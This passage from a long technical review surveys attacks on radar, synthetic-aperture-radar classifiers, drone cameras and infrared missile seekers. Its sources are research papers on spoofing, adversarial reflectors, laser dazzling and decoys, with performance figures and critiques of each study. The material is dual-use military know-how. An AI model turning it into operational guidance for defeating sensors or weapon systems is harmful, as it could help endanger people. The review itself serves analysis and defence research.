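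CFAR detection does not protect against a single well-made copy of the pulse, because the copy exceeds the threshold as a real echo would and the test does not depend on where the energy came from.

### Physical tests on car radars

*MadRadar* (Hunt, Angell and colleagues, 2023) describes an attack that exploits the weakness in the reference cells and tests it with real transmitters. Car radars send chirps, signals whose frequency rises steadily, and measure distance from the frequency difference between the outgoing chirp and its echo. The attacker's equipment receives six frames of the victim's chirps, estimates their timing and slope, and predicts the next frame. To add an object, it sends a slightly delayed chirp. To remove one, it sends a chirp with a very similar slope, which spreads clutter over the cells around the real object and raises the detection threshold there. Doing both at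 once makes the object appear to move.

In 90 percent of 100 physical trials, the false object appeared within 9.7 metres of the intended distance and 1.8 metres a second of the intended speed. In a removal test, a car drove away from the radar at about 9 metres a second, and the radar lost it as soon as the attack began, at a distance of 50 metres. In another test, the car to be hidden carried the attacker's equipment, and the radar showed the car approaching while it was pulling away.

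The team built the victim radar from a software-defined radio. It worked at 1.5 gigahertz, far below the 76 to 81 gigahertz of car radars, and could not separate objects less than about 6 metres apart. This coarse resolution accounts for much of the error in placing false objects. In simulations of a full-scale radar, 90 percent of false objects fell within 1.1 metres of their intended positions. The attack did not falsify an object's direction, so the attacker had to be in the same direction from the radar as the false object, but could be at a different distance.

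*Millimeter-Wave Automotive Radar Spoofing* (2022) reports creating false objects over the air on automotive-grade radars, which MadRadar lacked, without needing to synchronise with the victim. It calls removing objects with noise "a trivial endeavor" if the attacker closely imitates the radar's chirps. As a countermeasure, it recommends hopping between frequencies at random.

Randomizing its signal protects a radar about as much as it protects a lidar. When Hunt and colleagues varied the start time of each frame by a few microseconds, the false objects landed in the wrong places. But when they then spread the clutter over about 1,000 metres of range, the real car still disappeared. A military radar that changes its pulse unpredictably should gain a little more protection, because a jammer then has to copy the current pulse and can place false targets only behind itself.

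Neither study included a learned component. Miroslav Pajic, one of the MadRadar researchers, said in Duke University's *Engineers Develop Hack to Make Automotive Radar Hallucinate* that the lessons extend to radar on cheap reconnaissance drones.

### Radar images and the networks that classify them

An ordinary radar with an antenna 1 metre wide and a wavelength of 3 centimetres illuminates a strip about 150 metres across at a distance of 5 kilometres, far too wide to show the shape of a tank. In synthetic aperture radar (SAR), an aircraft or satellite sends pulses from many points along its path, and software adds up the echoes in phase as if a single very long antenna had received them. Each pixel in the resulting image may cover 30 centimetres, and the radar works at night and through cloud.

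In such an image, a vehicle appears as a cluster of bright spots, where metal corners reflect the signal straight back, beside a dark shadow. Networks now do much of the classifying because people find these images hard to read, there are too many to read in time, and networks significantly outperform the older statistical methods (Lemeire, Law and colleagues, 2025, *SAIPAS*). However, labelled images are scarce because flights are expensive and many collections are secret, so a network can easily memorise peculiarities of its training set.

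Most published attacks use MSTAR, a set of radar images that DARPA and the US Air Force Research Laboratory collected in the 1990s. It shows ten types of vehicle from all sides, and every image of a given type shows the same vehicle on the same piece of ground.

### Metal reflectors beside a vehicle

SAIPAS simulates an attack that needs no transmitter. The attacker places corner reflectors, each made of three metal plates at right angles, on and around a vehicle. Each reflector returns a strong echo over about 90 degrees of viewing direction, so four facing different ways leave at least one bright spot in every image.

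Earlier work assumed that the attacker knew the direction from which the radar would look. Lemeire and colleagues instead searched for one arrangement that works from all sides. They modelled the echo of each reflector for every viewing angle, passed it through the steps that turn echoes into a SAR image, and added the result to the real MSTAR image. The search then maximised the average

(1/N) × Σ loss(network(vehicle imageₙ + reflector imageₙ), true type)

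over N views, where the loss is large when the network gives the true type a low probability. Four reflectors have 13 adjustable values: two coordinates and a tilt for each, and one rotation for the whole set. A genetic algorithm, which repeatedly keeps and recombines the best arrangements, found the values.

The table gives the share of images that the network, AConvNet, classified correctly before the attack and wrongly after it. Its accuracy without an attack was 99.6 percent.

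| Reflectors | Viewing direction | Images misclassified |
|---|---|---|
| Four, optimised | unknown | 69.1% |
| Four, random positions and tilts | unknown | 7.4% |
| Three, optimised | unknown | 40.7% |
| Eight, optimised | unknown | 82.2% |
| One, optimised | known to within 45° | 47.3% |
| One, optimised | known exactly | up to 99.2% |

The random arrangement is the most informative comparison, because its reflectors were equally large and faced all four directions. Bright clutter alone barely affected the network, so most of the effect came from fitting the arrangement to the network. The last row is much weaker evidence, because Lemeire and colleagues tested that arrangement only on the image they had used to compute it.

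An attacker without access to the target network can compute the reflector arrangement on a different network. Reflectors optimised against AConvNet fooled AlexNet in 76.9 percent of cases, more often than they fooled AConvNet itself. Arrangements computed on other networks transferred less well, and MobileNetV2 was the hardest network to fool.

In these figures, any misclassification counts as a success for the attack. Eight of the ten MSTAR types are fighting vehicles, such as the T-72 tank and the BMP-2 troop carrier, and a crew gains little if the enemy's software mistakes one of them for another. The network also cannot classify an image as containing no vehicle. The reflectors might make the vehicle easier to find for a system that first searches a wide image for anything bright.

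The simulation doesn't account for echoes that bounce between the vehicle and the reflectors, or for reflectors hidden behind the hull. MSTAR's brightness scale is arbitrary, so the team assumed that a reflector's peak would be half as bright as a typical vehicle's brightest spot. The reflectors are positioned relative to the vehicle, so a crew that moves has to realign them. According to Lemeire and colleagues, nobody has yet physically demonstrated an attack of this kind on a SAR recognition system.

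### Making ships darker

In *Towards Physically Realizable Adversarial Attenuation Patch against SAR Object Detection*, Zhang, Qin and Wang (2026) attacked YOLOv5-M, a detector that has to find objects as well as name them, using satellite images of ships. Most adversarial patches replace part of an image with a conspicuous pattern. Theirs subtracts brightness from the ship, and its average strength is a fixed fraction of the brightness already there.

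On 100 test images, the patch lowered the detector's mean average precision from 97.9 to 37.2. The detector missed 41 percent of the ships instead of 4 percent, and its false detections rose from about 4 in 100 images to about one per image. The patched images also degraded the performance of larger YOLOv5 models and the newer YOLOv11. The best of three older patch methods lowered mean average precision only to 64.0, but the comparison was uneven because the team used the ground-truth labels to position and size its own patch on the ships and placed the older patches at random.

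The limits on the patch's strength and position are meant to keep it within what a jammer could produce. Zhang, Qin and Wang model the jammed image as the image formed from the real echoes plus a jamming signal. They do not work out that signal or transmit it, and they tested only edited images.

A jammer would have difficulty darkening a ship in a satellite radar image, because it can only add a signal to the ship's echo. The added signal would have to cancel the echo, with its peaks aligned to the echo's troughs. Removing 90 percent of the echo's power requires a phase error under about 18 degrees, which is less than 3 millimetres of path at a wavelength of 5.6 centimetres. The jammer would have to hold that accuracy for many reflecting points on a rolling ship while the satellite passes. It could more easily brighten the sea around the ship, but the study did not test that perturbation.

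### Networks that recognise the ground

A network can seem to resist attacks on a target because it makes little use of the target. Zhang, Qin and colleagues (2026) call this "negative robustness" in *SRAW-Attack*. If a network has learned to tell vehicle types apart by the ground around them, altering only the vehicle changes little that the network uses, so a tester would rate the network as robust even though it barely recognises vehicles.

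In MSTAR, each target type was imaged on its own piece of ground, so a network can easily learn to identify a target by its background. Both this study and SAIPAS drew their training and test images at random from the same scenes, so an accuracy of 98 or 99 percent does not show that a network would recognise a T-72 in a different field, even without an attack.

Zhang and colleagues base the claim on earlier studies and on heat maps, which estimate how much each part of an image contributed to the network's answer. The maps were brighter on the background than on the vehicle. Heat maps are suggestive rather than conclusive. A more direct test, which the study does not report, would be to erase the vehicle from the image and count how often the network still outputs the right type.

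The paper's attack lays a three-by-three grid of control points over the image and shifts them to bend the picture slightly. It limits the distortion more tightly in the central square, which holds the vehicle, than in the eight squares around it. Across eight networks, the attack caused errors in an average of 78.6 percent of the images they had classified correctly. Eight existing attacks that did not treat vehicle and ground differently achieved between 70 and 74 percent, so exploiting the background added only a few points. The advantage was larger against a network trained on adversarial examples, where the new attack succeeded in 63 percent of cases and the best of the others in 50 percent.

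Zhang and colleagues concede that physically bending a SAR image "remains challenging". They suggest deceptive jamming as a possible method and leave it to future work. For now, the practical lesson for testing is that a robustness score on MSTAR may be high for the wrong reason.

### Recognising the jamming itself

Learned components can also help a radar counter jamming. The best countermeasure depends on the type of jamming, since changing frequency may escape noise on one band but does little against a repeater that copies whatever it receives. In *A Unified Anti-Jamming Design in Complex Environments* (2025), one network identifies the type of jamming and passes the result to a second, trained by reinforcement learning, which chooses the countermeasure. If the first network misidentifies the jamming, the second bases its choice on the wrong type.

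Designers usually convert the received signal into an image of frequency against time, in which each type of jamming leaves a characteristic pattern, and train an image classifier on these images. The classifier can recognize the types it was trained on even when the jamming is weaker than the receiver's noise. *Compound Jamming Recognition Under Low JNR Setting* cites a network with more than 99 percent accuracy at a jamming-to-noise ratio of −3 dB.

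An ordinary classifier divides a total probability of 1 among the types it knows, so it assigns an unfamiliar signal to one of them. The 2022 study from Xidian University that described the jamming variants proposes measuring how concentrated the probabilities are:

C = 1 − H / log₂N, where H = −Σ pₖ log₂pₖ

Here N is the number of known types and pₖ the probability given to type k. With eight known types, a network that gives one of them 0.93 and the others 0.01 each scores about 0.81. If it instead gives two types 0.4 and 0.3 and the other six 0.05 each, it scores about 0.22. The software labels any target that scores below a threshold as unknown. To set the threshold, the designers treat some of the known types as unknown during training.

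This works only if the network spreads its probabilities across classes when its input is unfamiliar. Zhong, Cui and Ji (2025) note in *Energy-based jamming pattern open set recognition via spiking wavelet transformer* that such classifiers are often overconfident on unfamiliar signals. Their paper is about communications jamming, but their classifier produces its probabilities in the same way.

Later methods do better, at least in simulation. *An Open-Set Recognition Method for Active Radar Jamming Signals* (2025), a preprint that has not been peer-reviewed, cites earlier work that recognised 30.7 to 86.8 percent of unknown types. It claims more than 90 percent for its own method when the jamming is 5 dB above the echo and the echo is above the noise. It adds that training a network to reject unknown jamming often makes it worse at identifying known types. Guan, Lan and colleagues (2025),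 in *基于深度学习的雷达有源干扰开集识别和未知干扰聚类方法*, simulated eight known and six unknown types and report a recognition rate above 91.4 percent when the jamming is over 5 dB above the noise. Their software also groups the unknown signals, which would help analysts label new types later.

These results come from different simulations and are not strictly comparable, but the networks seem to need a stronger jamming signal to reject an unknown type than to name a known one. That gap favours replay. In the earlier example, the matched filter strengthens a copied pulse by 30 dB relative to noise, so a copy 10 dB below the noise at the antenna would be 20 dB above it after filtering. Such a copy could create a convincing target but be too weak for a classifier that examines the unfiltered signal.

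The unknown types in these tests are also fairly unchallenging. Researchers generate them with the same kind of simulator and the same radar pulse as the known types, whereas an enemy could design a new type to resemble a known one. *OSCJC*, a method for handling compound jamming published in *Defence Technology*, adds experimental data to its simulations and reports better accuracy than competing methods.

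Even a familiar type of jamming causes more errors when its parameters change. *Robust HRRP Recognition under Interrupted Sampling Repeater Jamming* (2025) tests a network that identifies aircraft from a range profile, a graph of echo strength along the length of the target, while a repeater adds false echoes. The network also receives information about the jamming. It was right about 97 percent of the time on both simulated and measured profiles when the jamming was like that in its training data. With different jamming parameters, its accuracy fell to 84 percent on the simulated profiles and 89 percent on the measured ones, which included profiles of the Airbus A319 and A320.

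## Lasers that dazzle drone cameras

An attacker can time or copy the pulses of a lidar or radar, but a camera emits nothing, so from a distance he can only add light. A laser suits this because its beam stays narrow for kilometres and the camera's own lens focuses it to a spot a few thousandths of a millimetre wide.

### What the light does to the sensor

A pixel saturates because it converts light into electrons and can hold only a limited number of them, for example 25,500. The lens makes saturation easy to achieve. The formulas in *Laser Safety Calculations for Imaging Sensors* (2019), from the German research institute Fraunhofer IOSB, imply that a lens multiplies the irradiance (power per unit area) of a distant laser by about

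(πd / 4λF)²

where d is the width of the lens opening, λ the wavelength and F the focal length divided by d. For a small camera with a 1.5-millimetre opening, an F of 2 and a green laser, the factor is about 1.2 million.

Some of the light lands outside the central spot, because diffraction at the edge of the lens opening spreads it into rings. The average brightness of the rings falls with the cube of the distance from the centre. The saturated patch ends where that brightness drops below the pixels' limit, so the cube of its diameter is proportional to the laser's irradiance, and

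diameter ∝ (irradiance / saturation irradiance)^(1/3)

A thousandfold increase in irradiance widens the dazzled patch of the image only tenfold. The same relationship limits how much a filter helps the camera's owner, since removing 90 percent of the laser light only roughly halves the patch's width.

Researchers first found the cube-root rule in experiments on infrared cameras. Schleijpen, van den Heuvel and colleagues (2007), in *Laser dazzling of focal plane array cameras*, explained the patch's growth by the way the optics spread light from a point. Benoist and Schleijpen (2014), in *Modeling of the over-exposed pixel area of CCD cameras*, tested a model of this growth with a green laser. The rule held at low irradiance, but at higher power the patch grew faster, probably because of scattering inside the camera. Light scattered by slightly rough lens surfaces fades more slowly with distance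 from the center of the spot than the diffraction rings do. If it fades with the square of the distance, for instance, a thousandfold increase in irradiance makes the patch about 32 times wider. Dirt, grease and scratches add lens flare, which appears as streaks, halos and haze across the picture.

This difference matters when a drone flies toward a vehicle with a laser beside it. As the drone closes from 800 metres to 100, the irradiance rises 64-fold. Under the cube-root rule, the patch becomes four times as wide, but the vehicle's image becomes eight times as wide. A patch that just covered the vehicle at 800 metres therefore covers half its width at 100. If scattering dominates, the patch can grow as fast as the vehicle's image or faster.

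Physically damaging a silicon sensor typically takes an irradiance six to nine orders of magnitude above saturation. In *Laser dazzling*, Steinvall (2023) considers damage generally harder to achieve than dazzling because it requires high-energy lasers with short pulses. After ordinary dazzling, the picture returns when the beam moves away.

### Trials on cameras and drones

In October 2018 a NATO research group, SET-249, mounted cameras on a cable car at Oberjettenberg in Germany and shone lasers up at them from the base station. Eberle, Kinerk and colleagues report in *NATO SET-249 joint measurement campaign on laser dazzle effects in airborne scenarios* that the dazzled area grew with irradiance and that dazzling was effective at around a few microwatts per square centimetre. They tested CMOS cameras, the type in most phones and drones, including one with a fisheye lens like those on very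 small drones. A used aircraft canopy substantially changed the dazzle pattern in the camera behind it, so a worn lens cover on a drone might do the same.

A 5-milliwatt laser beam that widens by 1 metre per kilometre is half a metre wide at 500 metres and, ignoring haze, delivers about 2.5 microwatts per square centimetre there. Even a weak laser can therefore disturb a camera several hundred metres away, although blanking most of the picture takes much more power. A drone could also detect the attack. At a SET-249 field trial called Moonraker, a prototype sensor measured the pulse rate of a laser 660 metres away to within 5 percent, according to SPIE, the optics society that published the work.

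Goyvaerts, Földes and colleagues (2024) tested complete drones in *Assessing laser dazzling effects on UAV cameras and collision avoidance*. At Belgium's Royal Military Academy, they aimed a green laser at commercial models in the laboratory and the field, while the drones carried out surveillance, attacks and manoeuvres around obstacles. The operator either held the laser on a weapon frame or tracked the drone by hand with a tripod and camera. The first results point to potential vulnerabilities in both the camera and the collision-avoidance system. Many small drones judge distance by comparing the views of two cameras, which they cannot do where the image is uniformly white. Collision avoidance is of little use during a drone's final approach, so losing the main picture should matter more at that stage. Belgium's army staff consulted the academy about dazzlers against drones in January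 2025, according to the Royal Military Academy's *Vraag voor een studie naar het gebruik van “Dazzlers”*.

Aiming the laser is probably harder than supplying enough power. A drone flying at 20 metres a second crosses a half-metre beam in a fortieth of a second. *Laser based drone vision disruption* describes an automatic tracker that found a drone's camera from up to 5 metres away and followed it at 2 to 4 metres a second. A 23.5-milliwatt laser was enough to dazzle the camera at 5 metres. The tracker's error reached 6.2 centimetres at the longer ranges, and the same angular error would make the beam miss by about 6 metres at 500 metres. A drone flying straight at the laser is an easier target because its direction from the laser hardly changes.

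Armed forces already own lasers that can dazzle cameras. TWZ's *Laser dazzlers for defending tanks against marauding drones are an untapped countermeasure* lists the rifle-like LA-9/P and the ship-mounted ODIN in US service, and says many of the larger designs have a stated role against drones. Laser Wars' *This Is What Laser Warfare Looks Like* discusses footage of blue beams during a drone attack on the Russian port of Novorossiysk. An open-source analyst identified the device as a cheap commercial laser, probably chosen because many camera sensors respond strongly to blue light. No official source has confirmed the identification or the reason for the colour, and the footage doesn't establish how many drones the lasers stopped.

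A drone dazzled in the last second or two before impact may still hit a fixed target by holding its course. A laser would protect a moving vehicle better, but the beam reveals the vehicle's position, as it does when aimed at a lidar, and simple software that steers toward the brightest point would guide the drone to the vehicle.

### Stripes from a rolling shutter

Many cameras have a rolling shutter, which exposes and reads the image row by row. A brief flash leaves a horizontal stripe across the rows being exposed at that moment. *Invisible Perturbations* (2020) describes creating these stripes by modulating the lamps that lit a scene. *They See Me Rollin'* (2021) describes aiming a light at the camera instead, which reproduced the effect on seven cameras. In a broader evaluation, the stripes significantly degraded object detectors while distorting the image less, by common measures, than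 a blinding attack.

Stein and Stern (2023), in *Imperceptible CMOS camera dazzle for adversarial attacks on deep neural networks*, placed a 5-milliwatt red laser beside a coffee mug in a dark room. A 0.92-megapixel camera photographed the mug, and ResNet50, a standard classifier, chose one of 1,000 labels for the picture. A very short laser pulse whitens all the rows that are exposing at that moment. The number of rows is the exposure time divided by the time it takes to read one row, which came to 37 in this camera. Four pulses per frame could therefore whiten 148 of the picture's 720 rows, or about a fifth.

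Stein and Stern used the classifier's gradients to choose when to fire the laser. Since the laser was not synchronised with the camera, they searched for a pulse sequence that worked on average over all starting times. With four one-microsecond pulses per frame, the classifier gave a wrong label in 85 percent of 254 physical trials. Pulses of about 70 microseconds raised this to 98 percent. In simulations with various objects, the average success rate was 90 percent.

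The eye averages the pulses into a faint glow. Stein and Stern calculate that a bystander would not notice the one-microsecond pulses from more than 5 degrees off the camera's axis, or the longer pulses from more than 15 degrees off. The stripes are obvious to anyone watching the video, including a drone's operator.

This would be difficult to repeat outdoors. The laser delivered about 50 milliwatts per square centimetre to the camera, more than 10,000 times the level that dazzled the cameras on the cable car. Maintaining that irradiance across a half-metre beam, wide enough to allow for aiming errors, would take about 100 watts. Cameras also use shorter exposures in daylight, and at an exposure of a tenth of a millisecond the same pulse would whiten only three or four rows.

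### Hiding a target or changing its label

A dazzled detector can return no detections, but a classifier like ResNet50 always outputs a label. If stripes destroy enough of the image, that label will change even if the attacker can't control the new one. Stein and Stern searched for pulses that lowered the correct label's score, without aiming for any particular wrong label. They didn't compare these with the same number of pulses fired at random, so the 85 percent doesn't separate the effect of the computed pattern from the effect of losing a fifth of the image.

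Either result may be enough to protect a vehicle's crew, since a drone programmed to attack only tanks will pass a tank that it misses or mistakes for a lorry. Control over the label would be more dangerous, because it could make the drone attack something it should spare, but the rolling-shutter experiment provides no evidence of such control.

The evidence for hiding is stronger, and one recent attack does it without any knowledge of the network. The attack in *Lights, Camera, Attack* (Domeke, Kühr and colleagues, 2026) targets cameras that merge several exposures of different lengths to keep detail in both bright and dark areas. The merging assumes that the light stays constant across the exposures. A pulsed lamp adds more light to some exposures than to others, so the merged picture may come out dark, washed out or low in contrast.

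Results varied widely across the eight cameras the team tested. On an iPhone 16 Pro, half the frames became extremely dark compared with a steady light. On a Wyze security camera, a third did, and the attack triggered the camera's low-visibility response in all ten trials, but steady or randomly flashing light never did. The team also tested a parked driver-assistance system running OpenPilot, an open-source program. The area around a traffic cone was severely dark in 23 percent of frames, and the display showed neither the planned path nor the blocked one that had appeared in the control trials. The team does not claim to know which part of the software caused this. The attack works best in the dark, at short range and almost head-on, and does not target cameras that capture bright and dark areas in a single exposure.

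Defenders can detect a dazzled camera with little computation by counting saturated pixels, but this method can miss frames that come out dark because they contain few such pixels.

### Protecting the camera

Ordinary protective filters block fixed wavelengths, but lasers are now sold in nearly any visible colour. Fraunhofer IOSB therefore developed a sensor that uses an array of tiny mirrors and colour-separating optics to suppress the laser's light. A second design records the scene in complementary colour bands, so a laser that saturates one band leaves the other usable. An attacker with a laser in each band would defeat it. SET-249 tried both approaches on the cable car.

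Ritt and Eberle (2017), in *Evaluation of protection measures against laser dazzling for imaging sensors*, compared ways of scoring how well imaging sensors withstand laser dazzling. One counts overexposed pixels, another rates how similar the image is to an undisturbed one, and a third tests whether the orientation of a triangle can still be made out. The triangle test is the closest to a drone's task of recognising shapes.

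Another approach puts a phase mask, also called a diffractive optical element, at the lens. This transparent plate has a microscopic relief that spreads the focused laser light over hundreds of pixels, which lowers its peak intensity but also blurs the scene. A neural network then removes the blur and fills in any areas that are still saturated. In *Learning to See Through Dazzle* (2024), Peng, Fleet and colleagues built a laboratory prototype whose mask cuts the peak a thousandfold. They designed the mask for one red wavelength and lit the scene in the same colour.

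The successor, NeuSee, covers the whole visible range. In *Learning to See Through Flare*, Peng, Gemar and colleagues (2025), from the Rochester Institute of Technology and the US Naval Research Laboratory, trained the shape of the mask and the restoring network together on 100,000 images. They target laser peaks up to a million times the saturation level, where an unprotected sensor may suffer damage. On 7,000 test images, with laser peaks from zero to a million times saturation, the restored pictures were 10.1 percent better than with the older mask, measured by the average difference between pixels. The paper gives inconsistent figures for how much better the new mask suppresses the laser, a factor of 5 in one passage and 100 in another.

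These results come from simulations in which the team shrank each image from 2,048 pixels a side to 256 to save computation, so a distant vehicle 40 pixels long became 5 pixels long. The mask works instantly and needs no power, but the network adds a delay that depends on the drone's computer.

### What the network paints in

Many different scenes can produce the same saturated patch, and a restoring network outputs only one of them. Both of Peng's systems train the network against a second one that learns to distinguish restored pictures from real ones, which rewards output that looks real. If most training images show empty ground in such places, the network may fill the patch with empty ground even where there is a tank. It could also add an object that isn't there, and a detector downstream could not distinguish that object from one the sensor had recorded. According to the 2024 paper,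 some earlier methods that encourage sharp edges can give erroneous results when the edges belong to unwanted objects or artifacts.

The mask partly answers the objection. It spreads light from every point of the scene as well as from the laser, so some of the light from a tank behind the patch lands on pixels that still work. The network recovers a noisy measurement from those pixels. The objection becomes serious when the saturated area is wider than the mask's spread, which can happen with strong lasers. If a mask cuts a peak of a million times saturation by a factor of a thousand, the peak is still a thousand times too bright. A mask a hundred times better would leave it ten times too bright.

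NeuSee's score cannot show whether the restored pictures depict vehicles correctly. A vehicle of 10 by 5 pixels occupies 50 of the 65,536 pixels in a test image, so erasing it would hardly change the average difference. A better test would place vehicles behind the laser in some scenes and not in others, run a detector on the restored pictures, and count missed vehicles and false detections.

Domeke and colleagues' defence compares the exposures before merging them and discards any that doesn't fit the rest, rather than repairing it. In a controlled test on night scenes, it caught the corrupted exposure in all 756 cases and rejected no clean ones, and the median error in brightness fell from 60 to 13 percent. The test ran on the team's own merging software, not inside a commercial camera. The defence also needs at least one good exposure, and a steady laser may corrupt them all.

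A network that restores dazzled images could keep a similar safeguard by passing on a map of the saturated pixels with each image. A tracker could then hold its last estimate of a target that disappears inside the saturated patch, and not start an attack on a target that first appears there.

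## Flares and infrared lasers against learned missile seekers

A heat-seeking missile's seeker detects the infrared light given off by engines, exhaust and warm hulls. A defender can release flares, which burn as decoys away from the target, or shine an infrared lamp or laser into the seeker. A directed infrared countermeasure (DIRCM) tracks the missile and keeps such a beam pointed at it. The effect of flares and beams depends on how the seeker turns infrared light into steering commands.

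### Rotating masks and pictures

Many older seekers have a single detector behind a spinning disc with clear and opaque sectors. A distant engine appears as a point of light, so the sectors chop its light into pulses. A cloud covers many sectors at once, so its light comes through almost evenly. In a common design, half of the disc is a uniform grey, so the pulses arrive only during half of each turn. Their timing within the turn shows which way the target is off centre.

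*Missile detection and destruction robot using detection algorithm* (2024) describes the classic countermeasure, a source brighter than the target and whose output varies in a set pattern. The detector receives this light together with the engine's, and the tracking logic computes a false direction from the sum. This is spoofing, because the detector still works normally. The pattern has to suit the type of seeker.

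A flare works on these seekers because one detector cannot separate two sources, so the seeker steers toward a point between them, closer to the brighter one. Its field of view is typically only 1 to 2 degrees, and a seeker that loses its target rarely finds it again. At 2 kilometres, 2 degrees covers 70 metres, and a fast jet can leave a flare that far behind in about a second.

Flares are hotter than engine nozzles, and a source at T kelvin emits most strongly at a wavelength of about 2,898/T micrometres. The peak is at 1.4 micrometres for a flare at 2,000 kelvin and 3.2 micrometres for a nozzle at 900 kelvin. A seeker that measures two wavelength bands can therefore reject a source that is too hot, without any learned component.

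Imaging seekers have an array of pixels and produce a picture. Westlake (2021), in *The Application of Deep Learning Algorithms to Longwave Infrared Missile Seekers*, a doctoral thesis at Cranfield University that the missile maker MBDA funded, explains how conventional software finds a ship in one. It slides a small box inside a larger one across the picture and computes

C = ((μT − μB)² + σT²) / σB

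where μT and σT are the average and standard deviation of the brightness in the small box, and μB and σB are those of the surrounding band. In an invented example, the sea has an average of 100 and a standard deviation of 5. A box on a ship, with an average of 120 and a standard deviation of 10, scores 100, while a box on open sea scores about 5. The software then extracts the object's outline and measures its shape, partly to tell ships from flares.

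A pulsing lamp does not give an imaging seeker a false direction, because the seeker has no mask and the timing of the light no longer encodes where it came from. A laser can still saturate the seeker's pixels, as it can in a drone's camera. A flare adds a second hot object to the picture, and it works if the software selects it instead of the target.

Ships fire flares that burn for 30 to 60 seconds and look about as large as the ship. The crew can place each one farther away than the last, so the missile moves from flare to flare until the ship is out of view. Westlake reports that infrared decoys succeeded well over 90 percent of the time until the mid-1990s, and that better seeker software has cut this to between 35 and 58 percent. He adds that directed lasers are not effective on their own, but that combining them with flares raises the chance of defeating a missile to 85 percent. He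 takes these figures from a textbook and earlier research and does not give the conditions they apply to. *Deep Learning Techniques for Missile Seeker Automatic Target Recognition*, also from Cranfield, notes that decoys and similar measures remain effective against imaging seekers in simulations.

### Home on jam

Unlike a flare, a laser mounted on the target can guide the missile to it. The dazzled patch may hide the target's outline, but it stays centred on the laser, so a seeker that can no longer recognise anything can still steer for the middle of the patch. Engineers call this "home on jam".

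In *The disruptive impact of dynamic laser dazzling on template matching algorithms*, Lewis, Borghgraef and Vandewal (2023) propose using a laser to create false targets instead of trying to cover the real one. They shone a 4.6-micrometre laser into a thermal camera sensitive from 3 to 5 micrometres. They projected silhouettes of aerial targets at the position of the laser spot and varied the light in space and time. They measured the effect with template matching, which compares a stored picture of the target, here at several sizes, with each part of the scene. Lewis and colleagues call their matching software AI, but template matching in its usual form has no learned component.

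They describe the results as promising, particularly with several false targets. The method would be harder to use at long range, because from kilometres away a laser turret a few centimetres wide is a point of light, and the seeker's optics determine the shape of the spot. The defender can make the spot grow, shrink or flicker by changing the laser's power. Drawing an aircraft's outline would take light from directions as far apart as its nose and tail, so the defender would need several sources or some way of spreading the beam.

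### Laser power and image correlation

Zheng, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Dazzling Evaluation of the Impact of a High-Repetition-Rate CO2 Pulsed Laser*, measured how much laser power makes conventional matching fail. Their laser, at 10.6 micrometres, shone into an uncooled thermal camera 50.8 metres away. Software extracted the edges in the picture and slid a template of the target's edges over them, computing at each position

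N = Σ(G − μG)(S − μS) / √(Σ(G − μG)² × Σ(S − μS)²)

G stands for the template's pixel values, S for the pixel values of the scene beneath it, and μG and μS for their averages. N is 1 for identical patterns and close to 0 for unrelated ones. The software takes the position with the highest N as the target, so it returns a position even when every match is poor.

Matching failed at 0.4 milliwatts when the target was 1.1 metres from the centre of the laser spot in the scene, and at 1.5 milliwatts when it was 1.7 metres away. The paper attributes the difference to the beam weakening with distance, but the range to the camera was the same in both cases. A dazzled patch that spreads as power rises explains it better. If the patch's radius grows with the cube root of power, reaching 1.7 metres instead of 1.1 takes 3.7 times the power, and the measured ratio is 3.75. That agreement may be luck, since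 neighbouring power levels in the test were up to four times apart and the number of dazzled pixels hardly changed between 0.4 and 1.5 milliwatts.

N measures damage to the image. The team judged by eye how much damage counts as failure, and set the threshold at 0.467 for the nearer target and 0.542 for the farther one. A score of 0.5 therefore means success in one case and failure in the other. Zheng, Wang and colleagues (2025) used the same method in *Interference evaluation of 10.6 μm pulse laser on infrared imaging systems* and again found that the laser creates many false edges, which seriously impair pattern recognition.

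Destroying the sensor took far more energy. In an outdoor test over about 2 kilometres, a quarter of the picture went permanently black when the sensor received roughly 3 joules per square centimetre.

### A small network against better decoys

Neural networks were first used in this kind of seeker as the last step after conventional processing. Westlake describes a tracker by Gray and colleagues in which ordinary code marks all pixels above a brightness threshold, groups them into objects and measures six properties of each object's shape. A single-layer network then labels each object a ship or a decoy, and the missile aims at the centre of the largest ship.

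In a simulator built by Chemring Countermeasures, the tracker was 99.3 percent effective against conventional decoys. This fell to 42 percent after researchers optimised the decoys' brightness and how the ship launched them. Westlake attributes the drop mainly to the threshold step, which assumes that ships are always brighter than their surroundings and merges overlapping objects into one. The network then rejected overlapping ships as decoys.

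If he is right, a network that processes the whole picture should do better, because it does not depend on a clean outline. But the same experiment suggests that, even for such a network, a score against one set of decoys is a poor guide to performance against the next, especially if the defender can run the seeker, or a good copy of it, in a simulator and search for decoy launches that work.

### Synthetic ships and a real frigate

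Westlake's own network processes the whole image. Navies rarely release infrared images of their ships, so he generated 972,000 synthetic ones, showing ten types of vessel from many angles, and trained the standard detector YOLOv3 on them. He tested it on 940 real frames of a Belgian frigate leaving the naval base at Devonport. The frames also contained buildings, a rocky shore, a buoy, reflections on the water and clouds.

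The test score combines recall, the share of ships that the detector finds, with precision, the share of its detections that are correct:

F = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

Plain synthetic images gave an F-score of 0.198. Adding varied seas, skies and background clutter raised the score to 0.818, with no false detections but almost a third of the ships missed. Westlake then added 8,343 ordinary photographs of ships from the internet, with their brightness adjusted to resemble infrared images. The score rose to 0.945, with a precision of 0.986 and a recall of 0.907.

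He describes neither flares nor lasers in the footage, so the 0.945 figure measures how well the network handles clutter in one harbour. It does not support his expectation that the next seekers will be "impervious to confusion by soft-kill countermeasures", which include flares and dazzling.

The score also somewhat overstates how well the model handles clutter. It is the best of 20 training rounds, all scored on the same footage, and Westlake also matched the brightness of the photographs to that footage. In his review of earlier studies, he warns that developing software on its test data can bias the result. Footage of a second ship on another day would have been a stronger test.

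Westlake's network had not been trained on the frigate's class, so it could not name the ship correctly. An earlier version labelled it a Japanese Akizuki-class destroyer in 62 percent of its detections and a Chinese Jiangkai II-class frigate in 30 percent. Westlake hopes that recognition will help missiles to spare neutral ships, a purpose for which a wrong name is worse than no name. He cites the American frigate Stark, which two Iraqi missiles hit in 1987, killing 37 sailors.

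### A network trained on flares

*Anti-Interference Recognition for Aerial Infrared Object Based on Convolutional Feature Inference Network* (2023) simulates missiles launched at fighters from 6 kilometres away, at angles all around the aircraft, while the aircraft releases 12 flares. The researchers cut the hot regions out of the simulated images and labelled each one as aircraft or interference.

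Their network is simpler than Westlake's. It scales each region to 64 by 64 pixels and passes it through two layers of filters. The filters come from principal component analysis, a statistical method that finds the patterns accounting for most of the variation among the training pictures. Only the classifier at the end uses the labels.

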